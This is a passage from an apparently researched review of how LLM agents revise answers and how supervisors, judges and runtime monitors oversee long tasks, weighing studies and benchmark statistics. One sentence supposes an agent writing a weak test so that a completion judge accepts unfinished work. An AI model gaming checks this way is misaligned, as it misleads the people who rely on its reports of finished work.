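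The team also asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 to score each of BBEH's 23 tasks for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task requires. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with ease of verification and 0.54 with reasoning required, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. Revision raised accuracy by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, but lowered it by 4.3 points on film recommendations, which scored low on both measures.

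The correlations vary widely between models. The correlation with ease of verification was 0.68 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro. These results are only suggestive, because there were 23 tasks and models supplied the scores.

Results in the word games were mixed. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the board and away from others. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reconsidered its clues, it changed 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Stav and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive revision. This is plausible, but Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and its score rose, so a high revision rate isn't enough to explain the loss.

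The study compared revision only with a single first answer. It did not test whether sampling several answers and voting would have done as well with the same amount of compute, so one of the main objections from 2023 remains unresolved.

### Repeating the same mistake

*Illusions of reflection*, the 2025 study in which about 85% of failed second attempts repeated the original fault, seems at first to contradict this. It tested how well eight models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, could write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test made up of short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

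Each model had to supply four puzzles. In half of the sessions it had to invent them, and in the other half it had to find existing trick questions not already in the test. Three judge models checked that each puzzle was clear, followed the rules on originality, and had one correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The harness reported which puzzles had failed, and the model explained what had gone wrong and tried to replace them.

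The share of valid puzzles rose from 23% to 44%. The 85% figure for repeated faults is less bad than it sounds, because a few faults were very common. If the second-round faults had been drawn at random from the overall mix, 74.7% would still have matched.

Most of the rise to 44% could also have come from trying again. The models revised only puzzles that had failed, so they couldn't spoil a good one. If each failed puzzle had received a new attempt with the original 23% chance of success, the total would have reached about 41%. The same calculation predicts 31% for invented puzzles, where the actual result was 28%, and 49% for existing puzzles, where it was 60%. So the second round seems to have beaten plain retrying only when models were looking for existing puzzles. In line with this, a plain instruction to replace the failed puzzles worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written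 reflection.

These results are compatible with the large gains on SAT. The 85% figure describes only second attempts that failed, so it doesn't measure how often a second attempt succeeds. A model can also check a SAT answer using only the clauses in its prompt, whereas to check that a puzzle isn't already in the test, it has to remember which puzzles are. A model that got this wrong once will probably get it wrong again. In one session, o4-mini chose a famous riddle about lily pads that double in area every day, wrongly reasoning that it was not in the test. When it tried again, it chose the same riddle for the same reason.

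Rereading gives a model more time to work but no new facts, so it seems most likely to help when the first answer was careless and least likely when the model lacks the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

### Rereading compared with answering again

If revision is often close to a new guess, it should be compared with one. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large. In one condition, the model saw its first answer and could revise it, and in the other, it answered again without seeing that answer. The team ran each condition ten times.

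In MalAlgoQA, a model picks which of four explanations would lead to a given answer to a maths problem. For four of the models, seeing their first answer changed the score by about half a point or less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse, scoring 80.9% when it saw its first answer and 82.9% when it didn't. On questions about the order of events, the only significant difference was a 1.8-point gain for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the paper's text does not mention.

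When models had to guess the star rating that went with a film review, seeing the first answer raised the average squared error for all five models, by 8% to 29%. Part of this increase probably came from the prompt, which presented the earlier rating as another person's and asked the model to agree or disagree. A more neutral prompt reduced the harm but did not remove it.

On MalAlgoQA, the models changed wrong answers between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes. This may not be enough to raise accuracy, because any change to a right answer spoils it, but a change to a wrong answer repairs it only if the new answer is right. By the formula, a model that starts at 80% accuracy improves only if its repair rate is more than four times its spoil rate. If one in three changes to wrong answers succeeds, the model has to change wrong answers more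 than 12 times as often as right ones to improve.

In a further test, Tao and colleagues told the models whether each answer was right, without revealing the correct one. Picking one of the other three options at random would fix 33% of wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, but Llama-3.1-405B and Mistral Large fixed only 17%. Much of the benefit came from the models not changing answers that were already right.

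Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer by revising without outside information. This is too strong as a general claim, because the clauses of a SAT problem already contain everything needed to check an answer, though the model still has to work through them. The argument is more convincing for film ratings, where the model has nothing further to work out.

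Some evidence also favours combining revision with voting. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) had four small open models solve each maths problem eight times, revise each solution over four rounds, and vote on the final answers. This beat voting over eight unrevised solutions in 18 of 20 comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, accuracy rose from 79.0% to 81.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 29.4% to 58.0% for the weaker Qwen2.5-1.5B.

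However, each round of revision used three calls to the model, so the full method needed 104 calls per problem, compared with 8 for the plain vote. A fair comparison would allow the plain vote many more solutions. Written criticism also contributed little, since Qwen2.5-1.5B still scored 55.6% when it reworked its solutions without it. The extra computation matters even more for agents, because one new attempt can take hundreds of steps.

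### Stronger models

As models improve, p rises and revision has to become much more precise to be worthwhile. Tao and colleagues also tested two newer models on MalAlgoQA. After revising its answers, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2 fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. At GPT-5-mini's initial accuracy of 96.8%, the repair rate has to be 30 times the spoil rate for revision to break even.

The errors a stronger model makes may also be harder to correct. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) tested three older models on 500 maths problems and asked them to check the ones they had got wrong. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems and corrected 5 of its 30 errors (17%). GPT-3.5 solved 66% and corrected 27% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and corrected 29%. DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that this difference could be chance. But if the 17% rate is accurate, DeepSeek-Chat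 would lose accuracy overall by changing just over 1% of its right answers to wrong ones.

False alarms don't necessarily become rarer as models improve. *Solver to System* (November 2026) found that newer Qwen models were better than older ones of similar size at identifying which part of a set of scientific materials contradicted the rest. But they reported contradictions in consistent materials about as often as the older ones did. The researchers supplied these materials, and a model may treat its own answers differently.

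A model that is already very accurate can still improve by revising its answers if they are easy enough to check. In the study by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro solved 97% of the SAT problems at the first attempt and all of them after revision. On the short-answer part of BBEH, it started at 80.9% and gained only 1.4 points. The researchers suggest that strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning towards their first answer, which would leave less for a second pass to fix.

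A harness can also try to revise only the answers that need it. Zhang trained small classifiers to select these answers from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the selected ones raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, using the classifier left accuracy at 56.1%, although revising every answer would have raised it to 83.7%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that the test data were separate from the data used to choose the classifiers. Training the model itself to revise is another way to change the two rates.

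## How do supervisors and monitors act while a task is running?

Supervisors and runtime monitors act while a task is running, whereas most reflection loops run only after an answer or attempt is finished. Supervisors and monitors differ mainly in what triggers them and what they can change.

### Progress records

*Magentic-One* (2024) describes an early design. A supervisor agent called the orchestrator directs four workers, which browse the web, read files, write code and run it. Before the work starts, the orchestrator writes a task ledger containing the known facts, the facts it still has to find, some educated guesses and a plan. During the work it also keeps a progress ledger, by answering five questions at every step:

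1. Has the team completed the request?
2. Is the team repeating itself?
3. Is it making progress?
4. Which worker should act next?
5. What should that worker do?

A counter goes up each time the orchestrator finds a loop or a lack of progress. While the counter is at two or less, the orchestrator gives the next instruction. Once the counter passes two, the orchestrator writes down what may have gone wrong, updates the facts and makes a new plan, and the harness clears the workers' contexts. In the online shop with the double charge, a worker could try a couple more changes to the "Pay" button before the orchestrator made a new plan that started from the server log.

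The evidence for this design comes from GAIA, a set of questions at three levels of difficulty that often require web searches, files or code. All the agents ran on GPT-4o. Performance fell by 31% when the researchers replaced the orchestrator with one that only chose which worker acted next. This is presumably a relative drop, since the full system answered 32% of the test set questions. The simpler orchestrator also had no plan, ledgers or loop detection and gave the workers no instructions, so the result doesn't show how much the progress checks contributed.

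The checks did not prevent all loops. When GPT-4o labelled the faults in the system's logs, the most common was repeating actions that weren't working, followed by accepting a result without enough verification.

### Judging when the work is finished

Magentic-One's orchestrator directs the work and also decides when it is complete. Some current products give the second job to a separate model.

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can type `/goal` followed by a completion condition. Each time the agent ends a turn, the harness sends the condition and the conversation so far to a smaller, faster model, the judge. The judge returns a short reason and one of three verdicts. "Not yet met" starts another turn, with the reason as guidance, while "met" and "impossible" end the loop. A simple rule also stops the loop if the agent keeps answering the judge for several turns without using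 any tools.

The judge can't run commands or open files, so it depends on what the agent has put in the conversation. For the shop, "fix the double charge" would be a poor condition, because the judge would have little evidence beyond the agent's own account. A better condition would require the agent to pass a test that sends the same payment request twice, and to leave all other tests unchanged. The judge could then read the test's output, though it might not notice if the agent had written a test that only clicks the button.

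Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a review loop for agents that run on Anthropic's servers. A judge with its own context window checks the agent's work against a rubric, a written list of criteria for the finished product. It marks each criterion separately and returns the faults to the agent, which revises its work. The limit is three rounds by default and 20 at most. The judge doesn't see the agent's reasoning, so that reasoning can't persuade it to accept a bad choice.

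Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that agents using this loop succeeded up to 10 points more often than agents in an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest tasks. In internal tests, success rose by 8.4% on Word documents and 10.1% on PowerPoint files. The announcement doesn't give baseline scores, model names or the number of tasks, or say who or what graded the results. If the same rubric was used for both revision and grading, some improvement would be unsurprising.

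OpenAI's Codex has a similar command but no separate judge. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, Codex uses the goal text to decide what to do next and whether the task is complete. When the feature appeared in April, Willison (2026) noted in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that it works mainly through prompts that the harness inserts at the end of a turn. The loop continues until Codex judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out, so a mistaken judgment can end the loop before the task is done.

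Neither company's documentation gives error rates for these decisions. A proper test would have to measure both stopping too early and failing to stop when the work is complete, because a judge that never accepts anything will never make the first error. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) does this by starting each of 24 tasks from two points, one where the work is complete and the agent should stop, and one where something is missing that the agent can still fix. The study compared four ways of deciding when to stop, over 576 runs, and found that reducing premature stops involved a trade-off.

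### A supervisor that waits for a trigger

A judge that reads the conversation after every turn can use many tokens on a long task. In *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (October 2025), Lin, Chen and colleagues describe a supervisor that runs only when ordinary code triggers it. They added this SupervisorAgent to Smolagent, an open-source framework in which a manager can delegate work to other agents, such as one that searches the web.

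After each step by any agent, a rule-based filter looks for three things, in this order:

1. An explicit error, such as a failed tool call or a crashed program.
2. Inefficient behaviour. On GAIA, the filter reports this when an agent's last five tool calls are identical, and also at every eighth step.
3. A tool output, or observation, of more than 3,000 characters.

If the filter finds none of these triggers, the agent continues without calling the supervisor. Part of the second trigger is a timer that calls the supervisor at every eighth step, even if nothing has gone wrong. The supervisor also shortens the final report whenever one agent hands its work back to another.

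When the filter calls it, the supervisor receives the overall task, the agent's own part of that task, a record of the agent's recent actions and a summary of its latest step. For inefficient behaviour, it also receives the record of every other agent, because a worker may be searching for something that another has already found. The supervisor then writes a brief analysis and chooses an action. The trigger limits its choice:

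| Trigger | Actions available |
|---|---|
| Explicit error | Guide, correct the observation, run a verification |
| Inefficient behaviour | Approve, guide |
| Overlong observation | Correct the observation |

If the supervisor approves, the agent continues unchanged. Approval is useful because repetition can be the right approach, such as when an agent has to page through a long table. If the supervisor gives guidance, the harness adds a hint to the end of the observation. A correction replaces the observation with a shorter or more accurate version and a note that the supervisor changed it. For a verification, the harness sends a question to another agent with its own tools and adds the findings to the observation. The supervisor can give guidance at most twice on each part of a task, so it can't keep giving hints indefinitely to a worker that doesn't follow them.

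Lin and colleagues illustrate the process with a GAIA question about a photograph of dogs wearing harnesses. The agent had to identify the brand, find a story on its website from 8 December 2022, and name the meat mentioned in it. In the supervised run, the agent was paging through an 82-page blog when the supervisor told it to search for the date instead. At a later review, the supervisor approved what the agent was doing. It also cut the search agent's report from 47,902 characters to 1,438, and the system correctly answered "bacon".

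Without the supervisor, Smolagent also paged through a blog, but on the wrong brand's website. It tried two more rounds of searching and gave up. The supervised agent had found the right website before it received any guidance, so the example doesn't show that supervision caused the different outcome.

More fundamentally, the filter can miss mistakes that produce no warning signs. Suppose the worker in the online shop wrongly assumes that the double charge starts in the browser. If its edits cause no errors, its commands all differ and their output is short, nothing will alert the supervisor until the next review, which happens every eighth step. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may trigger the supervisor too rarely because they make fewer obvious mistakes.

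### Cheaper runs, but no more successes

With GPT-4.1 as both worker and supervisor, the system solved the same number of GAIA tasks with and without supervision. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| GAIA tasks | Smolagent alone | With supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (53 tasks) | 33 (62.26%) | 33 (62.26%) |
| Level 2 (86 tasks) | 46 (53.49%) | 44 (51.16%) |
| Level 3 (26 tasks) | 5 (19.23%) | 7 (26.92%) |
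| All (165 tasks) | 84 (50.91%) | 84 (50.91%) |
| Average tokens per task | 527,760 | 371,120 |

The changes on levels 2 and 3 were two tasks each way, which could easily be chance. The supervisor's benefit was the 29.68% drop in tokens, even after counting the roughly 57,000 tokens per task it used itself, or 15% of the supervised system's total.

A second attempt raised the success rate much more than supervision did. Smolagent alone solved 96 tasks (58.18%) when either of two attempts could count, up from 84 with one attempt. Two attempts cost roughly twice as much, and counting either one assumes that someone can tell which answer is right. With the supervisor, two attempts solved 97 tasks, so supervision again made almost no difference to the success rate.

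The size of the saving is also uncertain. It was 16.6% in the results for two attempts and 26.5% in those for three. If these figures are averages over all the attempts so far, the second attempt saved nothing, since it used about 408,000 tokens per task with supervision and 407,000 without, while the third saved 42%. The overall saving is probably real, but one set of runs isn't enough to measure it well.

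Much of the saving came from shortening long observations. Without this step, it fell from 29.7% to 16.0%. Turning off error correction or guidance instead reduced the number of tasks solved, but only by five and four out of 165 respectively. Shortening also accounted for nearly all the delay. The average task took 321 seconds with the full supervisor, 236 seconds without shortening and 234 seconds with no supervisor. The supervisor may also omit or invent details when it condenses very long pages, and Lin and colleagues found that agents sometimes needed apparently useless text, such as a sign that a page continued below.

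On the ten GAIA tasks per level that used the most tokens, the supervisor halved token use, and successes rose from 12 to 14 out of 30. Some of the drop in token use may be due to how the researchers chose the tasks. If they chose tasks on which Smolagent had used unusually many tokens in the baseline runs themselves, repeating those tasks without a supervisor would probably have used fewer tokens too.

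Adding a supervisor to a lean system can also increase its token use. AWorld, another framework, solved 7 of these 30 tasks without a checker, using an average of 155,000 tokens. With its own checking agent it solved 9 and used 354,000, and with SupervisorAgent it solved 11 and used 224,000. The paper reports the last result as a 37% reduction, which is correct relative to AWorld with its own checker, but it is a 45% increase over AWorld without one.

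### A supervisor in contact with its workers

*PILOT in the Loop* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, August 2026) describes a supervisor that stays in contact with its workers throughout a task. PILOT extends Pi, an existing harness for coding agents. The supervisor and the workers run on the same model, whose weights don't change, but each has its own context. The workers' contexts fill with commands, output and failed attempts, while the supervisor's contains mostly the goal and recent events.

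A worker can notify the supervisor of its progress or a risk and keep working, or it can ask a question, which pauses it until the supervisor replies. The harness delivers the worker's final result, and alerts the supervisor if the worker hits an execution error or becomes inactive. After any of these events, the supervisor can read the relevant part of the trajectory, then either steer the worker by adding guidance that the worker reads at the start of its next turn, or abort the worker's session. The supervisor can also start new workers, including several at the same time.

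In one task, a worker built on Kimi-K2.6 had to write a program for Core War, a game in which programs try to disable each other in a simulated computer's memory. The worker spent more than 20 minutes adjusting its own designs, which kept drawing matches they needed to win. The supervisor told it to stop, find a published program and test that against the actual opponents. The worker did so and passed.

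Another, much more specific correction went to a worker built on GLM-5.1 that had split a neural-network calculation across several processes and added the same constant in each, so the total contained it several times. The supervisor told the worker to add the constant once, after combining the results. The worker did so and, after a further repair, passed all 13 tests.

PILOT relies more on the worker's judgement than SupervisorAgent, which uses code to decide when to call the supervisor. A PILOT worker that is confidently wrong may not send a notification or ask a question, so the supervisor may hear nothing until the result arrives. This could be a serious limitation, since Rahman and colleagues found that agents rarely notice their mistakes without an error message.

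Xiao and colleagues compared PILOT with four other harnesses on each of three benchmarks, using the same model in every harness. SWE-bench Pro has longer, harder software issues than the original SWE-bench, and SWE-bench Multilingual covers several programming languages. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over two runs.

| Benchmark | Model | PILOT | Best other harness | Pi |
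|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | GLM-5.1 | 71.9 | 66.9 (OpenCode) | 65.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Kimi-K2.6 | 71.3 | 66.9 (Pi) | 66.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GLM-5.1 | 54.7 | 53.7 (Mini-SWE-Agent) | 51.8 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Kimi-K2.6 | 65.1 | 59.1 (Pi) | 59.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GLM-5.1 | 71.6 | 69.8 (Pi) | 69.8 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Kimi-K2.6 | 73.7 | 75.9 (Pi) | 75.9 |

PILOT came first in five of the six comparisons, all except SWE-bench Multilingual with Kimi-K2.6. The paper's text puts PILOT second there, but its table shows that OpenCode, at 74.1%, also scored higher. For every harness, the results exclude 43 Multilingual tasks and 198 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose environments couldn't run some of the harnesses.

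Pi is the most informative comparison because PILOT adds supervision to it. PILOT scores about three points higher than Pi on average across the six rows. This is good evidence that the complete system is somewhat better than Pi, but weaker evidence that steering is the reason, because the paper has no ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what it contributes.

It does contain a manual count of successful Terminal-Bench runs in which the supervisor identified a real problem, the worker followed its advice, and the corrected approach succeeded. These made up 2.3% of successes with GLM-5.1 and 10.6% with Kimi-K2.6. They were most common on hard tasks and absent from easy ones.

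With GLM-5.1, this kind of steering helped in about 3 of the 128 successful runs. PILOT had 11 more successes than Pi over the two sets of runs, so steering can explain only a small part of the gain. The rest might come from keeping separate contexts, starting new workers, checking results before stopping, or chance. With Kimi-K2.6, steering helped in about 13 successful runs and PILOT had 8 more successes than Pi, so steering could explain the whole difference. But some of the 13 might have succeeded anyway, and the paper doesn't count the runs in which steering turned a success into a failure.

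Xiao and colleagues also do not report token counts for these runs. A supervisor that can replace a worker, or start several at once, gives the system something close to extra attempts, so Pi might have done as well with the same number of tokens and a second try.

### Saving skills between attempts

PILOT's supervisor can also write down useful procedures, called skills, for later workers. To test this, Xiao and colleagues had the system attempt all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks in repeated rounds. Every run in a round started with the same library of skills and notes. During a run, the supervisor could add to or revise its copy of the library, without knowing whether the run would pass. At the end of the round, the harness kept the changes from runs that passed the verifier and discarded the rest.

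The success rate rose from 66.3% in the first round to 80.9% in the best later round with GLM-5.1, and from 68.5% to 80.9% with Kimi-K2.6. Output per task, including the supervisor's, fell from 28,500 tokens in the first few rounds to 16,300 in the last few with GLM-5.1, and from 41,900 to 22,100 with Kimi-K2.6.

The main limitation is that the tasks stayed the same. The prompt told the agents to save exactly one skill per task and name it after the task. By the end, the libraries held 83 and 81 skills for 89 tasks, so the system was largely following its own notes on problems it had already solved. That would be useful to a team that repeats the same jobs, but the experiment had no held-out tasks, so it provides little evidence about new ones. The verifier also decided which notes were worth keeping, which is help that users often can't provide.

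The headline gains also look larger because they use the best of 20 rounds. If chance alone moved the score by about 3 points from round to round (one standard deviation), the best round would be nearly 6 points above the average. The starting scores were also low. PILOT had reached 71.9% and 71.3% in the ordinary tests without saved skills, and the gains over those scores are 9.0 and 9.6 points.

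Two other harnesses, OpenCode and Pi, repeated the tasks with GLM-5.1, the same instruction and the same initial library. OpenCode's best round was 7.9 points above its first, and Pi's was 2.3 points above its first. These figures have the same bias as PILOT's, so the comparison suggests that PILOT gains more from repetition than the other two.

### The cost of false alarms

Interrupting a run can make an agent perform worse. Vasudev and colleagues also tested their failure-predicting judge on 30 GAIA tasks, where every version of the intervention made all three agents worse. Even under the best version, the success rate of the agent built on MiniMax-M2.1 fell from 46.7% to 16.7%. A judge with 14 billion parameters predicted failure no better than one with 0.6 billion. How the agents reacted seemed to matter more than the judge's size. MiniMax-M2.1 recovered after 12% of interventions and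 GLM-4.7 after 25%. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running about 50 tasks with and without the monitor before relying on it.

The simplest intervention is to save money by stopping a run that seems likely to fail. Stopping can't rescue the run, so r is zero in the earlier formula and the success rate can only stay the same or fall.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent on 100 bugs at $1 each. The agent fixes 70, so each fix costs $1.43. The company then adds a monitor that checks every run halfway through. It stops 15 of the 30 runs that would have failed, but also 7 of the 70 that would have succeeded. Stopping 22 runs halfway saves $11, so the company pays $89 for 63 fixes, or $1.41 each. If the monitor itself costs two cents per run, each fix costs $1.44, which is more than without the monitor, and the company gets seven fewer fixes. If the monitor had stopped only one good run, each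 fix would have cost $1.36, including the cost of the monitor.

A monitor lowers the cost per success only if the percentage it saves in spending, net of its own cost, is larger than the percentage of successes it loses. In the example, it saves 9% of the spending but loses 10% of the successes, so the cost per success rises slightly.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (*StopLoss*, 2026) tested this trade-off in October 2026 on software repairs by GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their monitor averages the predictions of five small models based on Qwen2.5-7B, trained on finished runs with known outcomes. It reads the last three actions and their results at step 5 and every third step after that. If the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold, the harness stops the run. They used other runs to set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of successful runs. They then applied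 the monitor to records of complete runs, so they knew how each stopped run would have ended.

For comparison, they gave the same information to larger models acting as judges. The table shows the results on 425 tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent | Monitor | Successful runs kept | Failing runs stopped | Change in cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Trained monitor | 99.0% | 5.0% | −4.5% |
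| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.8% | 14.3% | +8.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.5% | 24.4% | +38.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.8% | 20.2% | +116.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Trained monitor | 100% | 0% | +0.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 5 | 95.7% | 32.3% | +34.7% |

The trained monitor saved money on GPT-5.6 Luna's runs mainly because it was cheap and rarely acted. It stopped 6 of the 119 failing runs and 3 of the 306 successful ones. It stopped none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs. Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor, but its checks cost $127, more than the work it avoided would have cost.

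Predicting failure was also much harder in Liang and colleagues' study than in the one by Vasudev and colleagues, whose judge ranked a failing case above a succeeding one 94% of the time. On GPT-5.6 Luna's SWE-bench Verified runs, the trained monitor did so 62% of the time and the GPT judges at most 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. Liang and colleagues compared only moments at which the agent had spent similar amounts, so a monitor couldn't score well by treating long runs as failures.

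Other studies report larger savings on different tasks. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) predicts failure from a model's internal activations, which requires access to its weights, and lets the developer choose what share of successful runs to preserve. With a target of 90%, the best settings cut generated tokens by 60.2% in TextCraft, a text-based crafting game, and by 54.9% in WebShop, a simulated online shop. With a target of 95%, the savings fell to 45.0% and 41.5%. An agent can also estimate its own chances of success during a run. In *BAGEN* (2026), stopping whenever the agent predicted that it couldn't finish saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used on failed runs, but lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 points.

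Thresholds may not carry over to new tasks. When Liang and colleagues applied the same trained monitor and threshold to GPT-5.6 Luna's runs on SWE-bench Pro, the monitor stopped 28% of the runs that would have succeeded, instead of the intended 5%. Successes fell from 144 to 104. The cost per success still fell by 24%, because total spending dropped by about 45%. That might be a good trade for a developer who has more similar bugs than they can afford to fix, but not for one who needs all 144 of these fixed.

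## On which long tasks have these methods been tested, and are the comparisons fair?

Researchers have tested these methods mostly on coding, terminal work and questions that require web searches. Many of the comparisons are hard to interpret, either because one system used much more computation than the other or because the benchmark was too small to detect the reported gain.

### The main benchmarks

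Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of jobs such as compiling code, training models and configuring systems. Each task has written instructions, a container with the starting files, a reference solution and tests, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). In SWE-bench Pro, agents make repairs and add features to existing software projects. GAIA consists of questions with one short correct answer each.

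In tau2-bench, the agent serves a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company, and has to follow a written policy. Another language model plays the customer and reveals information gradually. In the phone company's tasks, the customer also has its own tools for changing settings on its device.

*AGENCYBENCH* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes 32 scenarios of up to five tasks that build on each other. In one, the agent writes a board game and then keeps adding features. For *LongCLI-Bench*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2026) started with about 1,000 course assignments and work projects, removed those that OpenAI's Codex handled well, and ended up with 20 programming tasks. Low scores on LongCLI-Bench are therefore partly due to this selection.

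| Benchmark | Size | Length | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 tasks | 3.4 hours for an expert, on average | Tests in the container |
| SWE-bench Pro | More than 700 tasks | Repairs that often span several files | The project's tests |
| GAIA | 165 questions | About 528,000 tokens each for Smolagent | Match with a stored answer |
| tau2-bench | Three domains | Dozens of messages and tool calls | State of the database or device; some required statements |
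| AgencyBench | 138 tasks in 32 scenarios | About 90 tool calls and a million tokens per scenario | Rubric applied by code or by judges |
| LongCLI-Bench | 20 tasks | More than 16 hours for an expert | Tests of new and existing functions |

A task that takes a person days may not take an agent long. On LongCLI-Bench, agents worked for an average of 9 to 30 minutes per attempt, depending on the model. On AgencyBench, agents averaged 18 to 84 minutes and 1.2 to 4.1 million tokens per scenario.

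Even within computer work, coverage is uneven. Game development accounts for 50 of AgencyBench's 138 tasks, and *TerminalWorld* (2026) warns that the tasks in terminal benchmarks often differ from what developers do every day. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also covers financial analysis and office work, but lists robotics, work with several users and tasks that unfold over long periods as gaps. There is very little evidence on whether supervisors or reflection help with a project that lasts for weeks while several people change the requirements.

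### The same model, harness and budget

A fair comparison should change only the check, because changing the harness can affect scores more than most checks do. On ten AgencyBench scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 50.8% in the harness that Li and colleagues built and 71.3% in Anthropic's. The same switch lowered Kimi-K2-Thinking's score from 50.5% to 44.6%. If researchers test a supervisor in one harness and a plain agent in another, the difference in scores may come from the harness.

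The systems should also have the same budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proposes comparing a multi-agent system with the best single agent on the same total budget, but it isn't obvious which tokens that budget should count. In a pilot for *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) found that a single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote. Under a limit on all tokens, a team of agents would have used most of its budget rereading the same prompts, so Yang and Shi limited only written tokens, including hidden reasoning. This seems sensible for comparing designs, but a company that pays for both read and written tokens would want to know the total.

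Comparing token counts is also misleading if the tasks differ. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which covers industrial operations, single-agent runs used nearly twice as many tokens as multi-agent runs because they included more of the token-heavy tasks.

The advantage of extra agents often disappears when budgets are equal. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that one agent did at least as well as several when both used the same number of reasoning tokens. The questions required several facts but were much shorter than the tasks above, so this is only weak evidence about long tasks.

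### A plain second attempt

If a check leads to another attempt, the natural baseline is a second attempt without the check. Suppose an agent solves 40% of tasks on its first attempt. If it has a 40% chance on every task, a second independent attempt raises the total to 64%. But if it has an 80% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, a second attempt raises the total only to 48%. Researchers therefore have to measure this baseline, because they can't calculate it from the first score.

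The baseline should also have the same help choosing an answer. If a reflection loop stops when the grading tests pass, plain retrying should stop then too. If neither system has access to those tests, both need another way to choose, such as a judge or a vote.

Finally, developers often adjust a check while looking at its results on a benchmark, so the gain may not carry over to other tasks. To address this, *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) splits Terminal-Bench 2.0 into 36 development tasks and 53 held-out tasks, with a similar mix of difficulty in each group, but the final score then depends on fewer tasks.

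### How large a gain has to be

If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its score is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). With 89 tasks and a 70% pass rate, this is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 89) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. The 95% margin of error is nearly 10 points either way. Each task is worth 1.1 points, so a five-point gap is only four or five tasks. The standard error is 6.3 points with 53 held-out tasks, and about 11 points on LongCLI-Bench's 20 tasks if the pass rate is 50%.

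Running two systems on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty in the difference between their scores, because neither can be given an easier set. Suppose a plain agent solves 62 of the 89 tasks and a supervised agent solves 67. If each had received its own random set of 89 tasks, the standard error of the 5.6-point difference would be 6.7 points. If they had received the same tasks, and the supervised agent solved ten that the plain agent failed while the plain agent solved five that the supervised agent failed, the standard error would be 4.3 points.

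This still isn't convincing evidence of a gain. Two equally good systems would split 15 such tasks at least this unevenly about 30% of the time. Even if the supervised agent had solved every task the plain agent did plus five more, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time. A five-task gain from one run per system therefore can't pass the usual 5% significance test. PILOT's 4.4-point lead over Pi with Kimi-K2.6 on Terminal-Bench amounted to fewer than five tasks, although it came from two runs.

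Averaging repeated runs reduces the noise from luck within a task. If 30 of the 89 tasks were coin flips and the agent always got the same result on the rest, its score would have a standard deviation of 3.1 points from run to run. Averaging four runs would halve that. But three runs on 20 tasks are less informative than one run on 60 tasks, because they still cover only 20 kinds of problem. Yang and Shi allow for this by keeping all the runs of a task together when they calculate their margins of error. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) also recommends reporting the spread and the worst results, since an average can hide occasional serious failures.

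### Test feedback and human plans

LongCLI-Bench includes a useful comparison with plain retrying. In its self-correction setting, the agent had three rounds and saw the previous round's test results before revising. In other settings, people gave the agent a plan without code, or answered up to three requests for help during the run.

| Method | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 15.0% | 16.7% |
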